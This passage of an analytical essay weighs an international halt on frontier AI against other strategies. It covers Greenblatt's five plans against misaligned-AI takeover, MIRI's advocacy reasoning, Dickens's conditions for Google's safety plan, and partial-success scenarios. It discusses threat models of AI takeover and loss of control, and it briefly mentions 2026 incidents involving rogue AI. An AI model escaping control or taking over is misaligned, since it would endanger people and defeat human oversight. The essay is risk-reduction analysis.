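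Raising a step's probability by two percentage points helps most at the weakest step. It multiplies the total by 1.2 if the step is at 0.10, but by only about 1.03 if it is at 0.60. This favours work on the decision step if a weak step is as easy to move as a strong one, which may not be true. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives some reason for hope. It describes persuading a policymaker as a series of levels, and reports that the typical senior policymaker its author meets starts below the lowest one. If many officials have never heard the basic argument, explaining it to them could be an easy way to make progress.

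But persuading officials may change nothing for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that various officials in Washington already agree with them but can't solve the problem until far more officials join in, including some in other countries. If so, persuading the first hundred could have almost no visible effect, even if persuading the next hundred would have a very large one. Early on, advocates can't easily tell whether their work is failing or just needs more time.

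Making one step more likely can also make another less likely. Suppose negotiators raise the chance of agreement from 0.5 to 0.6 by accepting weaker inspections, which lower the chance of enforcement from 0.7 to 0.5. The product of the two probabilities falls from 0.35 to 0.30, even though the negotiators would probably feel they had made progress.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In October 2025 Greenblatt set out five plans for reducing the risk that misaligned AIs take over, ordered by how much political will each requires. His Plan A is different from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which he later helped write.

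| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | Gain about ten years, invest heavily in safety and let AI advance slowly under control |
| B | The US government | Secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AIs, perhaps in a makeshift way |
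| D | A small team inside a company | Uses a limited share of the company's compute to get safety research out of AIs and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the main task is to create political will |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Based on how likely and how risky each plan is, he concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

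The overall risk in a framework like this is the sum, over all five plans, of each plan's probability multiplied by the risk under it. People can lower the sum by reducing the risk under a given plan or by making a better plan more likely. Invented probabilities show why the first approach favours C and D. Suppose his Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and C and D have 60% between them. Removing the whole 7% risk under his Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.35 points. The much more modest step of lowering the average risk under C and D by 0.6 points would lower it by 0.36 points.

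A halt looks better under the second approach. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to his Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. To match that, researchers would have to lower the average risk under C and D by about 1.1 points. The gain would be smaller if the extra point came from B or C, where there is presumably less risk to remove. Greenblatt's recommendation therefore depends on a judgement that political will is harder to increase than the quality of safety work at companies, at least for the people he is addressing. He can consistently recommend C and D while helping to write a plan for governments that he thinks are unlikely to adopt it.

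MIRI would instead dispute how much work on Plan C or D reduces the risk. If months of hurried research with AIs can't solve alignment, a great deal of that work might lower the risk only from 95% to 94.9%, and it wouldn't be valuable just because those plans are likely. On that view, most of the likely scenarios end in catastrophe even with the extra work, and effort does more good in unlikely ones.

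His framework also predates the employees' letter and the incidents of 2026. Those events could have raised the chances of the more ambitious plans, but they could equally have made a company more ready to carry out Plan C well, which would strengthen his case for working at such a company.

### MIRI's case for working at low odds

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its 2024 strategy that policy efforts like a push for a halt seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Until shortly before then, MIRI had placed more hope in technical research, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. It came to rank policy higher because it lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time and found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had predicted. It lost hope partly because GPT-3.5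 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected.

MIRI's *The Problem* ranks other routes low because of its view of alignment, which is that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. On that view, a company that takes more care than its rivals but uses the same methods would lower the risk very little. *AI is not inevitable*, which announces an advocacy group called Evitable, also compares its plan with the alternatives. It offers no guarantee of success, but its author hasn't heard a better plan and thinks the barriers are political rather than technical.

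This argument ranks the routes by their chances of success, which isn't quite the ranking an advocate needs. A route with a 2% chance can be a worse choice than one with a 1% chance if nobody can do much to improve the first. MIRI therefore also needs its claim that political will can change quickly, and it has offered evidence for this several times:

- In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom, a level of interest that Bourgon says MIRI would not have predicted at the start of that year.
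- In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its conversations with policymakers as meaningfully more productive than a year earlier, and reported that members of Congress had said its leaders' book influenced them.
- In June 2026, Anthropic came out in favour of making it possible to slow frontier AI development or pause it for a while. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) called this an excellent time to press politicians for a halt.
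- By the autumn, MIRI could add calls from chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, along with a series of incidents involving rogue AI.

These are real changes in what people discuss, but neither leading government has sought a halt. They are also weak evidence about what MIRI's own work can achieve, because ChatGPT, statements by well-known scientists and the incidents probably changed opinion more than MIRI did. Members of Congress also have reasons to be polite to authors who visit them. If MIRI now expects opinion to keep changing faster than it predicts, it should already have raised its estimate, so past surprises can't justify treating the odds as both very low and about to rise.

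Bourgon thought that laying the groundwork for a halt could be useful even if policymakers rejected one at first, because they might become more alarmed later, for example after a disaster that people survived. A group that starts work only once they are alarmed will probably be too late to shape the response.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with its choice. In a note to the 2024 strategy, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued that the organisation was better suited to research in the medium and long term. She expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. One reader objected that MIRI had given up on alignment too early, because by their count only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to it, and many of them shared the same assumptions.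 Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, so a field can look stuck until somebody drops a mistaken idea. The example shows that a sudden solution is possible, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely one is before superintelligence arrives.

An estimate of the cost per life saved might lead a donor to choose AI over malaria, but the donor can't use it to choose between a halt and research at an AI company, because almost any work on AI risk looks excellent by that measure. MIRI, for example, spends little for the size of the problem. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its central projection for 2026 was $8 million. If $8 million of its work raised the chance of a successful halt by 0.01 percentage points, and a halt cut the risk of extinction by 70 points, the work would save about 560,000 of the 8 billion people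 alive in expectation, at around $14 each. Similar assumptions would make even the work that MIRI considers hopeless look excellent.

Choosing between a halt and other routes requires evidence about which efforts change anything, and such evidence is scarce. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, said that MIRI tries many unusual projects that each have a small chance of working, and that donors should expect many failures and an occasional great success. A sceptical reader asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew. Sabien named the early theoretical research and the book. He still considered an ambitious research effort of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. It is reasonable to judge a gamble by its odds rather than its result, but outsiders can't tell from one failure whether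 the chance of success was 20% or 0.2%.

### What the rival routes need

Work inside AI companies also depends on a chain of conditions. Michael Dickens, who blogs about AI safety, examined Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* he lists eight conditions that it needs:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
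2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out protective measures.
3. Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that will help with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or don't need it to be aligned.
6. Google uses enough of its compute for alignment research instead of something more profitable.
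7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't itself a threat to humanity's existence.
8. An AI that is strong but not superintelligent can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens says that the plan fails if any one of the eight conditions fails, and that the full list would be longer. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to 17%. A critic of halts who accepts a low combined probability for the five steps should be willing to do the same calculation for this plan.

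This calculation has the same faults that critics find in estimates for a halt. The conditions aren't independent, because gradual progress makes it easier to find both the time and the danger level. The fifth condition can be met in three ways, and if each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 87.5%. Google could also notice that a condition had failed and change course. If the plan failed, a catastrophe still wouldn't be guaranteed, since alignment might turn out to be easy. A list of eight conditions also isn't necessarily worse than a list of five. Dickens accepts that the comparison depends on the probability that all the conditions hold together, though he thinks shorter lists usually do better.

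Even if Google met all eight conditions, its care might not help if a careless competitor reached superintelligence first. A halt deals with this problem directly, but it depends on governments. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments would also rely on several of Dickens's conditions, because AIs would do much of the alignment research. However, researchers would have years rather than months to find out whether those conditions held.

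A common proposal is to test models and pause only if they become dangerous. A commenter in *Debate series* argues that this relies on more things going right than an immediate pause does. People have to still care when models become dangerous, and the tests have to work and still be relevant. The comparison leaves out that an immediate pause needs far more political agreement now.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* applies similar reasoning to a US national project, in which the government races to superintelligence and then controls its development worldwide. The government would have to keep its lead, keep terrorists from getting the technology, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware and methods, and avoid building misaligned AI. It would then have to turn its technical lead into decisive power over other countries while preventing anyone at home from seizing that power. The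 paper rates the risks under this and three other scenarios.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

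These ratings come from advocates of a halt. They can be used to estimate (R₀ − R₁) in the formula, but not P. The paper itself lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's disadvantages and calls a halt an incomplete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to resume AI development.

Human enhancement is the other route that MIRI's leaders favour. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't try to align superintelligence at their present ability, and that more intelligent people should do it later. Soares has also suggested that regulators could recognise successful enhancement much more easily than the point at which AI development becomes safe. But the technique has to work, governments have to allow it, enough of the people it produces have to choose alignment research, and they have to finish that research before anybody builds superintelligence.

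Because of the last condition, enhancement usually isn't an alternative to a halt. Enhanced children would take decades to become researchers, so most people who expect superintelligence by 2035 should expect enhancement to help only if a halt provides the time. People with longer timelines can expect it to help even without a halt. Suppose someone sees a 2% chance that a halt delays superintelligence by forty years and a 10% chance that superintelligence takes forty years without a halt. If enhancement would succeed half the time in either case, the halt contributes one percentage point to its chance of success and slow AI progress contributes five.

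### When only part of the chain succeeds

The formula for overall risk assigns a failed halt the same risk as no attempt. But a failed attempt could leave behind inspection technology, trained inspectors, a year of delay or a narrower agreement. It could also leave the world worse off. The following invented figures are for a pessimist who puts the risk without a halt at 95%.

| Outcome | Chance | Change in risk (points) | Effect on overall risk (points) |
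|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps succeed | 1% | −70 | −0.70 |
| A deal gains three years, then ends | 4% | −10 | −0.40 |
| No halt, but countries use its verification tools for a narrower deal | 15% | −2 | −0.30 |
| A deal collapses after a large build-up of compute | 2% | +4 | +0.08 |

The net effect is a fall of 1.32 points, of which full success accounts for only 0.70. If this pessimist looked only at the total, they would undervalue the work by almost half.

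For someone who puts the risk without a halt at 40%, partial success could reverse the answer. Suppose full success lowers the risk by 15 points, the short deal by 5 and the narrower one by 1, while a collapse after compute has built up raises it by 30. With the same chances as before, trying for a halt raises the overall risk by 0.1 points. That person might still support a halt that keeps compute from accumulating, or work only on the verification tools.

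A deal that collapsed after two years might still help. Two years is far less than the ten in Greenblatt's Plan A, but it is within the range for his Plan B and much longer than the months available under Plan C. The delay would be less useful if governments spent it arguing about inspections and companies spent it preparing to race. It would help most if someone had already decided what safety work to do in that time, so better plans at companies and a partly successful halt can each make the other more useful.

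MIRI's fallback is an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments later decide to. Governments could build it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. MIRI's researchers argue that it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and that some of the same work, such as finding out what other countries' AI can do, would be useful even under a US national project. They admit that somebody could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and shared control would reduce that danger.

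Building an off switch in advance could raise the total without making any government more willing to halt. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a leading government becomes alarmed enough to seek a halt. If nobody has prepared, the remaining four steps have a 10% chance of all succeeding, because negotiators and engineers run out of time. If the tools are ready, that chance rises to 20%. Preparation then doubles the total from 1.5% to 3%, so an engineer who helps build the tools might contribute as much as a campaigner who doubles the chance that a government seeks a halt.

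Campaigners still have a reason to be wary of partial measures. In its communications strategy, MIRI predicts that the usual political process would turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into ineffective compromises. It therefore chose to speak bluntly, even at the risk of losing invitations, and hopes that policymakers who fully understand the danger will pass strong enough laws. A weak law could lower the chance of a halt by satisfying alarmed voters, but working inspection technology is unlikely to lower it.
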